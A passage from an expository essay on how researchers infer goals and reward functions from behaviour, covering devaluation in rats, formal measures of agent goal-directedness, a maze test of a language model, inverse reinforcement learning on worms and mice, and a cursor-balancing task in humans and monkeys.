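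*Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* repeated two experiments in which stress had seemed to turn goal-directed behaviour into habit. This time the unstressed participants were also insensitive to devaluation, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to change. As with Iguchi's rats after 2 days, this insensitivity was not enough to show that the behaviour was a habit.

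### Agents as systems that would adapt

The devaluation test shows what an animal does when something about its world changes, and AI researchers have used the same idea to define an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A robot that follows a fixed rule is not an agent on its own either.

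Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choose left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that wants the cheese should go right. If the experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the chances of reaching it by going left and by going right swap, so the mouse should go left. The chances also swap if the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. Changing the ice alters what an action produces, as contingency degradation does, while moving the cheese alters what each square is worth, as devaluation does for a pellet.

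The method can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure using such interventions correctly identifies a system's decisions and objectives, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can make all the changes required. Neither assumption holds reliably for rats or people.

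The mouse may learn about each change over many trials, whereas the rat gets no chance to learn during the devaluation test. A rat with a firm habit could therefore count as an agent under Kenton's definition, since it might eventually stop pressing if the lever kept delivering pellets that disgusted it. Kenton and colleagues accept the equivalent result for machines. An existing thermostat would not adapt if somebody rewired its heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat for such a heater, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training of a game-playing program as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer learns. Withholding food during the devaluation test lets experimenters examine the rat's current policy separately from the learning that could still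 change it.

The answer also depends on what the researcher includes in the model. If the model leaves out what an agent values, the procedure labels the direct causes of that thing as the objective instead. If a model of the rat included pellets but not nourishment, the procedure would label pellets as the final goal.

### Scoring a mouse's choice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, whereas Kenton's definition gives a yes or no. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Under the paper's definition, a decision D is goal-directed with respect to a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, to the extent that the hypothesis that D is optimising U predicts D well.

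Their simplest mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it or away from it. Utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The hypothesis has to allow for imperfect mice, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence, and for each level they use the most random policy that achieves it. Here that policy is

P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

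where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese, much as it did for the walkers in Baker's mazes. The score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting β gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the log-probability that a coin toss would give them:

score = max over β of E[log P(choice)] − log(1/2)

Take a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = log 2, because e^β is then 2, e^−β is 0.5, and 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. The same calculation works for other mice:

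| Behaviour | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | log 2 | 0.19 |
| Always towards the cheese | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | −∞ | 0.69 |
| Always right, wherever the cheese is | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can instead be made negative when a mouse does worse than chance.

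The mouse that always turns right scores zero, so the measure does detect that kind of habit. But a mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese purely out of habit would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that wanted to eat it, because the two behave identically in the conditions where researchers observed them. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest applying the measure under interventions like Kenton's. If the experimenters first made the cheese disgusting, the mouse that wanted to eat it would stop approaching, while the habitual mouse would continue.

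The score also depends heavily on which outcomes researchers choose to measure. A system whose behaviour is perfectly regular gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. A system may also get a low score only because nobody measured the outcome it was pursuing.

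### A maze without cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), raises several objections to this measure. In one, a mouse explores a maze that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at finding cheese there, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, unless the definition is qualified, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

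The measure doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it gives every mouse in the empty maze a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero in a footnote, but reply that it is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. The remaining objection is that a mouse searching hard for cheese scores the same as a mouse that doesn't care. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, because they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the goal is absent.

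Outcome devaluation does better here. In its final stage no press produces a pellet, so, as in a maze without cheese, every rat would score zero with respect to pellets. Yet rats that still like the pellets press more than rats that have come to dislike them, which indicates that they were pressing to get pellets. The test succeeds because the experimenters control what each rat has learned beforehand and compare rats with one another instead of with an ideal strategy. It would not help an observer who found a single mouse in an empty maze and knew nothing about its past.

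### Cheese, this cheese, or any food

Rajcic and Søgaard asked how specifically to describe a tennis player's goal, and the same question applies to a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later.

Devaluation can answer some of these questions. Before the test, Iguchi and colleagues let rats eat either ordinary laboratory chow or the food they had worked for. If the rats had been pressing only to relieve hunger, both meals should have reduced pressing about equally. Rats trained for 8 days pressed less after eating the food they had worked for than after eating chow, so they wanted that food in particular, or something about it such as its taste. The participants who ate their fill of M&Ms and kept pressing for Fritos provide similar evidence.

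But each experiment can decide only between descriptions that predict different behaviour in it, and finer descriptions are always possible. Separating taste from nourishment would take another experiment, such as the ones with sweeteners and mice. No experiment could separate two descriptions of the same thing. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, an astronaut flying to the Evening Star learns from an astronomer that she is heading for Venus. Making Venus worthless would make the Evening Star worthless too, though she might not realise it immediately.

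The measure can even favour the wrong description. In one simulation, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching any of four squares and computed an optimal policy, which headed for the nearest one. The policy scored 18.9 for the actual reward and 35.4 for the best alternative a search found. A narrow goal can score higher because fewer policies do well on it, so reaching it seems less like luck. Removing the reward from the nearest squares would help decide between the two descriptions if the agent could plan a new route, but a fixed policy would still head for the same squares.

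Devaluation also helps little with Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice competing for one piece of cheese. A mouse that moves away may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing, and the other mouse has to work out which. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, without assuming that each agent has a definite internal goal.

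### Newer measures and a useless key

*The Veto Variable* (2026) briefly answers the general worry that goals are interpretations by arguing that a formal measure at least makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, since they object mainly to calling the result objective.

Other researchers have tried to separate what a system wants from what it can do. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a method that first estimates a system's abilities and then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve using them. Rajcic and Søgaard think this method could in theory handle cases like a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move.

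*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores how stable a system's goal is. A system that only reacts gets 0, one that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect gets 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context gets 2. Stability alone can't identify a goal, because an overtrained rat's behaviour is also extremely stable. The rat keeps pressing the lever after the food loses its value, which suggests a habit.

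*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to devaluation. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a small maze to a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model picked up the key it needed every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another maze, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

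The model mostly adjusted when the key was no longer useful, so it was not simply collecting keys. Its remaining tendency to go for the key resembles a habit, but the model had not practised in these mazes the way a rat practises pressing a lever. It may have learned from its training text that keys usually matter, or it may have misjudged the layout.

Arghal and colleagues examined how the model represented the maze by training *probes*, small programs that try to read particular information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, along with some of the model's planned moves, and the model's actions broadly matched this information. Researchers can therefore compare an action with the model's representation of the maze as well as with the real maze. A wrong turn that fits a mistaken map is not necessarily evidence that the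 model isn't pursuing the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard had been pessimistic about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could do no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned. However, Arghal and colleagues had the easier problem of reading a single model's activity while it worked, and they looked for positions and plans instead of the goal itself. Finding the goal square on the model's internal map shows that the model keeps track of the square, but a model with only a habit of moving towards a marked square would have to do the same.

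## Reward functions inferred from worms and mice

A devaluation experiment tests whether a rat is pressing a lever for a food the experimenters have chosen. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the rewards from the animal's recorded behaviour, without a candidate chosen in advance. Researchers have applied IRL to flocking pigeons, migrating shearwaters and rats moving freely in a square arena, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

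*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that Stuart Russell, when he introduced IRL, suggested using it to model human and animal behaviour because such models are difficult to specify by hand. The best-known early success was in engineering, where researchers used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Andrew Ng and Russell set out the mathematics in 2000. The observer knows which states and actions are possible, how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The observer then uses a record of the agent's states and actions to find the reward function that the agent was maximising.

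A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every course of action then earns zero and whatever the animal did was optimal. More data can't rule this reward function out. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, credit Ng and Russell with showing that inferring rewards from behaviour is an ill-posed problem, meaning it has no single solution.

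Most researchers therefore add an assumption about how the animal chooses. The usual one makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(action a in state s) = e^Q(s,a) / (sum of e^Q(s,b) over all available actions b)

Here Q(s,a) is the reward for taking the action plus the discounted value of what can follow. This rule is called *softmax*. If every reward is zero, all the Q values are equal and the animal should choose at random. If a mouse at a fork turns towards water nine times out of ten, that turn must have a Q value higher than the other by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Zero reward is therefore ruled out, because under this assumption every departure from random choice is a sign of reward. But an animal that wanted nothing might not move at random, and this matters a good deal for worms.

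### Worms on a temperature gradient

A nematode worm of the species *Caenorhabditis elegans* that has lived at a constant temperature later seeks out that temperature if it had plenty of food there, and avoids it if it starved. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) raised worms at 20 °C and placed 80 to 150 at a time on an agar plate that was warmer at one end. The temperature across the plate ran from 14 to 20 °C, from 17 to 23 °C or from 20 to 26 °C, and software tracked the worms for an hour. The fed worms gathered near 20 °C in all three ranges.

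A worm could reach 20 °C in several ways. It might favour temperatures close to 20 °C, or it might favour warming when it is too cold and cooling when it is too warm. To distinguish these strategies, Yamaguchi and colleagues described each worm's state by two numbers, the temperature and its rate of change. They left out the worm's position on the plate because a worm cannot know it.

Their model balances where the worm would drift anyway against where it would benefit from going:

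π(next state | current state) ∝ P(next state | current state) × e^v(next state)

The researchers observe the policy, which is the left-hand side. P describes undirected movement, in which the worm keeps crawling roughly as before, with random disturbances. The value v of a state is the total reward the worm can expect from there onwards, minus the penalty for departing from undirected movement. After choosing P, the researchers can estimate v from the tracks and use another equation to convert v into a reward function.

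Suppose that a worm can move to a warmer or a cooler state and goes to the warmer one 73% of the time. The difference in value is then

v(warmer) − v(cooler) = log(0.73/0.27) − log(P(warmer)/P(cooler))

The first term on the right is about 1. If undirected movement would take the worm each way half the time, the second term is zero, so the warmer state is worth 1 more. If undirected movement would lead to the warmer state 73% of the time, the two terms cancel and the worm has no preference. The preference inferred from the same tracks therefore depends on what the researcher assumes about undirected movement.

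With their choice of P, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fed worms valued a steady 20 °C most. The worms placed a higher value on warming below 20 °C and on cooling above it. The researchers call this strategy directed migration. Fed worms also tended to crawl along lines of constant temperature, whatever that temperature was. Starved worms did this too, but they showed no directed migration and valued 20 °C less than the temperatures around it.

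Statistical tests support these conclusions. A model that used only temperature predicted the fed worms' next states significantly worse than the model that used both numbers (p = 0.0002). When the researchers scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times while keeping their general smoothness, neither strategy appeared as strongly as in the real data (p < 0.001 for both). The scrambling test rules out aimless wandering as an explanation, but not a different kind of purposeless movement.

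The strongest evidence that fed worms use the rate of temperature change comes from worms that lacked particular sensory neurons. Removing the ASI or AWC neurons had little effect on the worms' behaviour or inferred values. Worms without AFD neurons headed for the cold, and their inferred values no longer depended on whether the temperature was rising or falling. Earlier recordings had shown that AFD neurons respond to how fast temperature changes, so if fed worms use that information, losing these neurons should remove directed migration, as it did. Because AWC neurons also sense temperature change, the result suggests that the worms need AFD neurons in particular, rather than any sensor of change.

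The findings depend on P, and Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a modeller is free to choose its form. They used a normal distribution and set its width by testing which width best predicted data held back from the fitting. Such tests can rule out some choices of P, because one set of values has to explain the worm's movements from every starting state. They can't rule out all of them, because if a modeller alters P to pull the worm towards some states and lowers v for those states by a matching amount, the predictions stay exactly the same.

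Comparisons between groups are safer. If fed and starved worms share the same undirected movement, any such error in P shifts both sets of values equally and cancels when they are subtracted. The conclusion that fed worms value 20 °C more than starved worms do is therefore firmer than any claim about what either group values alone, unless hunger also changes undirected movement.

### Steering without choosing a side

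Muneki Ikeda, one of the researchers on the 2018 study, later helped develop an account of the same behaviour that contains no rewards. In *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2021), Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo simulated a small circuit running from the AFD neuron to the motor neurons in the worm's neck. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for connection strengths that made the simulated worm move towards warmth as real worms do.

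Eight of the 200 searches produced a good match. The eight circuits had no obvious pattern of connections in common, but they all straightened the worm's path while the temperature was rising and curved it more while the temperature was falling. The slight differences in temperature that a worm feels as its head swings from side to side had no effect on steering, so the simulated worms did not need to detect which side was warmer.

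To test whether this rule was enough, Ikeda and colleagues let it set how sharply a simulated worm curved and left the direction of the curve to chance. The worms still migrated towards warmth, and on average they curved towards it, because a worm facing the warm end keeps going while one facing the cold end bends until it faces somewhere else. The steering rule did not produce the migration alone, since the simulated worms also made sharp turns with the frequencies and directions recorded from real worms, and these turns help with migration. The circuits are fitted models, and nobody has measured their connection strengths in a living worm.

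The two accounts need not conflict. "Below 20 °C, warming is valuable" may be a good summary of what the steering rule achieves, in which case the value function gives the worm's behavioural objective. But the two might still predict different behaviour in an unusual environment. If experimenters slowly warmed the whole plate evenly, the temperature would rise equally whichever way the worm crawled, so the value function would give it no reason to crawl straight. Under the steering rule, it would crawl straight anyway.

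### Thirsty, tired or exploring

Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that each group of worms had one fixed reward function for the whole hour. This assumption is less plausible for a mouse that spends a night in a maze, since it may drink, lose interest in water and want something else.

Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published recordings of mice in a labyrinth in 2021, and several research groups have since tried to infer rewards from them. Two groups of ten mice moved freely through the dark labyrinth for seven hours. It has 127 locations, or nodes, and at each one a mouse can go left, go right, turn back or stay. One group had limited access to water before the experiment and could drink at a single dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group had not been short of water and had none in the labyrinth.

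Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, represented a mouse's changing motives with a few fixed maps. Each map u assigns a reward to every node, and a weight α says how much that map counts at time t:

reward at node s and time t = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + ...

The weights can change only gradually, because thirst and fatigue are assumed to build up slowly compared with the time a mouse takes to choose a turning. For the water-restricted mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another centred on the entrance, which the paper labels "water" and "home". For the other group, it found an "explore" map.

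Ashwood and colleagues first tried the method on simulated animals in a five-by-five grid. They had set the rewards themselves, so they could check the results, and the method recovered both the maps and the changing weights accurately. This shows that the method works when an agent chooses by softmax and its motives change gradually, but not that mice behave this way.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, argue that mice change goals abruptly. In their model, a mouse has one "intention" at a time. Each intention has its own reward function, and the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. The water-restricted mice usually began a trip "thirsty" and took the direct route to the water, then became "tired", returned to the entrance and stayed there. The other mice switched from "exploring"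 to "tired".

This model predicted the turns of both groups better than the gradual one did, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that abrupt switching describes natural decisions better. But part of its advantage may come from a more accurate way of calculating rewards. They give this as the reason their model did better in a simulated grid even when both models had only one intention and so could not switch. The maze data support abrupt switching more specifically, because adding intentions greatly improved their model's predictions for the thirsty mice but barely improved the gradual model's.

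Later models include the mouse's memory. A mouse that has just drunk has little reason to seek water, even when standing next to it, so Ke and colleagues let the chance of switching depend on the mouse's location and let rewards depend on the last few places it visited. Remembering more places quickly becomes impractical, since two remembered nodes make 127 × 127 = 16,129 combinations. Sheng and colleagues replaced the fixed memory with a small neural network that summarises the mouse's path so far. Their model predicted unseen behaviour better, scoring −0.65 compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model (closer to zero is better).

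| Model | How goals change | Goals of the water-restricted mice |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Gradually, as weights drift | Water, home |
| Zhu and colleagues | Abruptly, depending on the current goal | "Thirsty", "tired" |
| Ke and colleagues | Abruptly, depending also on location | Three goals, consistent with water, home and explore |
| Sheng and colleagues | Abruptly, depending on the path so far | Water, home, explore |

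All the models show these mice heading for the water and for the entrance. The water result is easier to trust because the experimenters had made the mice thirsty and so had independent grounds for expecting it. "Home" and "tired" are both labels for going back to the entrance, but "tired" attributes a feeling to the mice that nothing in their tracks shows. They may have gone back because the entrance felt safe, or because they had drunk enough and had no reason to stay.

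The models disagree about exploring. Sheng and colleagues write that their three goals match those found by both Ashwood and colleagues and Ke and colleagues, but the gradual model found only two maps for the thirsty mice, and its "explore" map belonged to the other group. The discrepancy arises partly because researchers decide how many goals to look for. In the model of Sheng and colleagues, the score for unseen behaviour kept improving as they added goals:

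| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

They chose three because the gains became smaller after that, the maze has two obvious events (drinking and going home), and Ke and colleagues had reported results for three. Zhu and colleagues used a statistical criterion that penalises complicated models, and it selected two. When they applied the same criterion to a different task, in which mice chose between two drinking spouts, either two or three intentions seemed reasonable, and they picked three as more biologically interpretable. They acknowledge that the number is a choice about how finely to describe a mouse's intentions, and the scores can't show that a mouse has exactly three goals.

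It is also unclear whether exploring is a goal in the same sense as getting water. Ashwood and colleagues introduce the idea of an "explore" map with reward spread evenly over the maze. A perfectly even reward would predict the same behaviour as no reward, with the mouse choosing at random among its four options. The "explore" goal of Sheng and colleagues has no main destination and only weak preferences between turnings, so it may just cover whatever behaviour the other two goals don't explain. The "exploring" intention of the mice that weren't thirsty is a better candidate for a goal, since it tends to keep them inside the labyrinth when they could leave.

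Some researchers doubt that an animal has one goal at a time. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse grooming its side, which may combine a grooming movement with a turning movement. Their model mixes such components in continuously changing proportions. But for mice in a maze, they too assume that the mice switch among separate strategies, each with its own reward function.

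### A mouse that seems to hate water

The maze studies compare models mainly by how well they predict turns that the researchers held back. This is a fair test of the predicted policy, but two reward functions that produce the same policy get the same score. A reward function can even reproduce choices made purely from habit. Suppose a mouse habitually turns left at a certain junction 80% of the time. If the left turn is given a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 and the right turn log 0.2 = −1.61, and rewards are set the same way at every other junction, a softmax model of the kind Ashwood and colleagues use will match the mouse's choice probabilities exactly, whatever the discount factor. These "rewards" only restate how often the mouse makes each turn. Ashwood and colleagues avoid this particular problem by assuming that reward depends on where the mouse is and not on what it does there.

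In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a whole family of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. To get from one to another, choose a number Φ for each state, called its *potential*, and change the reward for every step to

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This is *potential shaping*. Suppose that a mouse can walk from a door into a corridor and from the corridor to some water, where the trial ends. Reaching the water is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything. The discount factor is 0.9. Now set the potential to 5 for the corridor and to 0 for the door and the water:

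| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the door into the corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Staying in the corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| From the corridor to the water | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |

A mouse with the shaped rewards should behave exactly like the original one, even though the rewards, read literally, describe a mouse that loves entering corridors and hates water. Walking from the door to the water is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the original rewards and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 with the shaped ones. Once the mouse is in the corridor, the shaped rewards give it −4 for reaching the water and −0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = −5 for staying in the corridor for ever. Going to the water is therefore better by 1, as it was with the original rewards.

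The same thing happens for any choice of potentials. Each step along a path adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever the mouse does from there. Softmax choices don't change either, because they depend only on the differences between the actions' values.

The assumption that reward depends only on location again removes the ambiguity, except for an unknown constant added to every reward, which Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge. A mouse in the labyrinth can always stay where it is, so a shaped reward for a location would have to be the same whether the mouse stays or steps to a neighbouring node, which is possible only if all the potentials are equal. But the assumption would be wrong for a mouse that dislikes turning round, since its reward would then depend on its action. Zhu and colleagues let rewards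 depend on actions. Their equations determine how the rewards for different actions at a node compare, but not their overall level, so the program has to set that level by convention.

### When the environment changes

None of this matters for predicting how a mouse will behave in the same maze. It may matter when the maze changes, depending on the change.

Potential shaping does not change the predicted behaviour if the only change to the maze is a new passage. If a shortcut leads from the door straight to the water, the reward for taking it is 1 under the original function and, by the formula, also 1 under the shaped one. Both exceed the 0.9 for the old route, so both functions predict that the mouse will take the shortcut.

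A change in the discount factor is more serious. If the mouse becomes impatient and its discount factor falls to 0.5, it should still go from the corridor to the water, because the water is worth 1 and staying is worth nothing. An observer who had inferred the shaped rewards would predict that the mouse stays, because under those rewards reaching the water is still worth −4, while staying in the corridor forever is now worth −0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...) = −1.

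Changing where a trial ends can cause the same kind of error. Suppose the experimenters start lifting the mouse out as soon as it enters the corridor, and put a sip of water worth 0.5 in a side room. The original mouse would go to the side room. The shaped rewards give 4.5 for entering the corridor, and the trial now ends before that amount is subtracted, so anyone using them would predict that the mouse will choose the corridor.

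Even the unknown constant can change which behaviour is best if a trial may end early. Adding 1 to the original reward for every step makes reaching the water worth 2 and staying in the corridor forever worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, so a thirsty mouse maximising these rewards would never drink.

Random outcomes create another ambiguity. If pressing a lever delivers water half the time and seeds half the time, the mouse's choices reveal only the average value of the two. Water worth 1 and seeds worth 0 would produce the same behaviour as water worth 0 and seeds worth 1. But if the experimenters reset the lever to deliver water nine times out of ten, a press would be worth 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Behaviour also reveals nothing about the reward in a chamber the mouse could not reach.

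The remedy is to observe the same animal in more than one environment. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that, for agents that choose by softmax, observing behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reward function stays the same across these conditions. In the labyrinth, an experimenter could move the water and see whether the mice soon followed it. The maze studies all analysed existing recordings, so they could not include this test.

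### When the model of choice is wrong

The ambiguities described so far arise even if the observer has the right model of how the animal chooses. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examined which errors in that model still let the observer infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

Their answer is encouraging for softmax, at least in the version that Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues use. If an animal chooses the best action 60% of the time where softmax would predict 90%, the observer will misjudge how much better that action is. But the inferred rewards will still favour the right policy as long as the best action is the animal's most frequent choice in every state. This condition fails if the animal makes the same mistake most of the time. For example, if a mouse habitually takes a wrong turning, the observer will infer that it wants whatever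 lies at the end of it.

Skalse and Abate found no such tolerance for errors about the discount factor or about what actions lead to. Suppose that a mouse can drink plain water now, worth 1, or walk one step further for sugar water, worth 1.5. It is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the sugar water is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to it at the moment of choice. Softmax then has it choose the plain water 56% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.25. An observer who knows that plain water is worth 1, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, calculates the value x of the sugar water from

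1 − 0.9x = 0.25

and gets 0.83. This observer concludes that the mouse likes plain water better. If the experimenters now place both drinks at the same distance, the mouse will usually take the sugar water, contrary to the prediction.

The maze studies also needed a discount factor. Sheng and colleagues used 0.97, while Ashwood and colleagues tried many values and kept the one that best predicted behaviour held back from fitting. If rewards can depend freely on actions, some reward function will fit the behaviour perfectly at any discount factor, as with the mouse that habitually turns left. Predictive accuracy can therefore help to choose between discount factors only because the model restricts what the rewards may be.

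In a further paper in 2024, Skalse and Abate concluded that even a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to a very inaccurate reward function. These theorems don't establish how often such errors occur, so they don't show that the inferred rewards for mice are badly mistaken. They do mean that a roughly correct account of how mice choose doesn't guarantee roughly correct rewards.

### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

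Measuring dopamine, which carries reward-related signals in the brain, might help to decide between reward functions that explain an animal's behaviour equally well. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) compared inferred rewards with dopamine recordings from mice that explored an open arena without any explicit reward. These were different mice from those in the labyrinth, so the results can't confirm that the labyrinth mice had goals such as "water" or "home".

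A camera had recorded the mice's movements, and software had divided them into ten recurring units such as grooming and sniffing. Wu and colleagues treated the current unit as the state and the next unit as the action, and inferred rewards from 159 sequences. They compared the rewards with dopamine levels recorded at the same time in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Average inferred reward and average dopamine level had a correlation of about 0.3.

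The program calculated the rewards from movements alone, so the correlation is evidence that the rewards captured something about the mice. The correlation is modest, since 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Wu and colleagues also report that the distribution of their inferred rewards resembled that of dopamine levels. This is weaker evidence, since they chose a skewed distribution for the rewards because dopamine signals were already known to be skewed. They do not claim to have recovered the one true reward function.

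A higher correlation would not necessarily settle the matter, because dopamine may not measure reward itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evidence that it reflects *reward prediction error*, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected:

prediction error = R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

V is the total discounted reward the animal expects from a state onwards. The prediction error is the reward received, plus 0.9 times V at the new state, minus V at the old state. This is the formula for potential shaping, with V as the potential. For the mouse, V is 0.9 at the door, 1 in the corridor and 0 at the water, where the trial ends. Once the mouse knows the route, its prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 on entering the corridor and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 on reaching the water. If it lingers in the corridor, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1.

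These prediction errors, used as a reward function, would produce the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for water. Rewards inferred from behaviour could therefore match the dopamine signal perfectly without indicating that the mouse likes water.

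## Monkeys and humans balancing an unstable cursor

The maze studies could not check the inferred rewards against an independent record of the animals' goals, because mice cannot be told what to aim for. People can, so experimenters can test whether a method identifies the instructed goal from a person's movements alone. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024) tested a method this way on twelve people and also applied it to two monkeys. The method chooses between two objectives that the researchers listed beforehand, rather than estimating an open-ended reward function.

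The task resembles balancing a pole. The subject moves one hand left and right, and a cursor on a screen moves according to

cursor velocity = λ(x + p)

Here x and p are the positions of the cursor and the hand, measured rightward from the centre, and λ sets the difficulty. The cursor stays still only if the hand is equally far from the centre on the opposite side. If λ is 3 and the cursor is 2 cm to the right, it keeps moving right at 0.6 cm per second when the hand is 1.8 cm to the left, and moves back at the same speed when the hand is 2.2 cm to the left. If the hand stays at the centre, the cursor's distance from the centre grows about twentyfold in a second. The human subjects' screen ended 10 cm from the centre, so an error of half a centimetre would carry the cursor to the edge in about a second. A trial succeeded if the cursor stayed on the screen for six seconds.

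A subject can succeed by keeping the cursor near the centre, which Sadeghi and colleagues call *position control*, or by keeping it still wherever it is, which they call *velocity control*. The second strategy works because a cursor that hardly moves can't reach an edge in six seconds. They compare the two strategies to driving on a winding road, where one driver may try to stay a constant distance from the median strip and another to keep a steady speed, and both may arrive at the same time.

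### The same game for both species

The monkey data came from two rhesus monkeys that Quick and colleagues had trained for a 2018 study. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited 18 students, divided them into three groups of six and matched the monkeys' conditions as closely as they could. The game became harder in steps until the player succeeded less than 10% of the time. After each trial, the students saw only "Well done!" or "Failed!", because the monkeys' reward had also been all or nothing.

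The first group was told only to do their best not to fail. As the game became harder, both these people and the monkeys succeeded less often, mirrored the cursor more closely with their hands, and reacted to its movements with less delay. This suggests that the two species play the game similarly, but we can't tell from this what either is aiming for, because simulated players with either objective showed the same trends.

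### Two simulated players

The simulated player had a hand weighing 1 kg, imprecise movements and senses, and a delay of 50 milliseconds before information about the cursor reached it. It chose its motor commands, u, to make a total cost as small as possible over the trial:

position control: cost = sum of (q × x² + 10u²)

velocity control: cost = sum of (v × (cursor velocity)² + 10u²)

The term 10u² represents effort, and q and v are large constants. If the cursor sits still 5 cm from the centre, the position controller's penalty is large, while the velocity controller's penalty comes only from effort. If the cursor crosses the centre at high speed, the velocity controller has the larger penalty.

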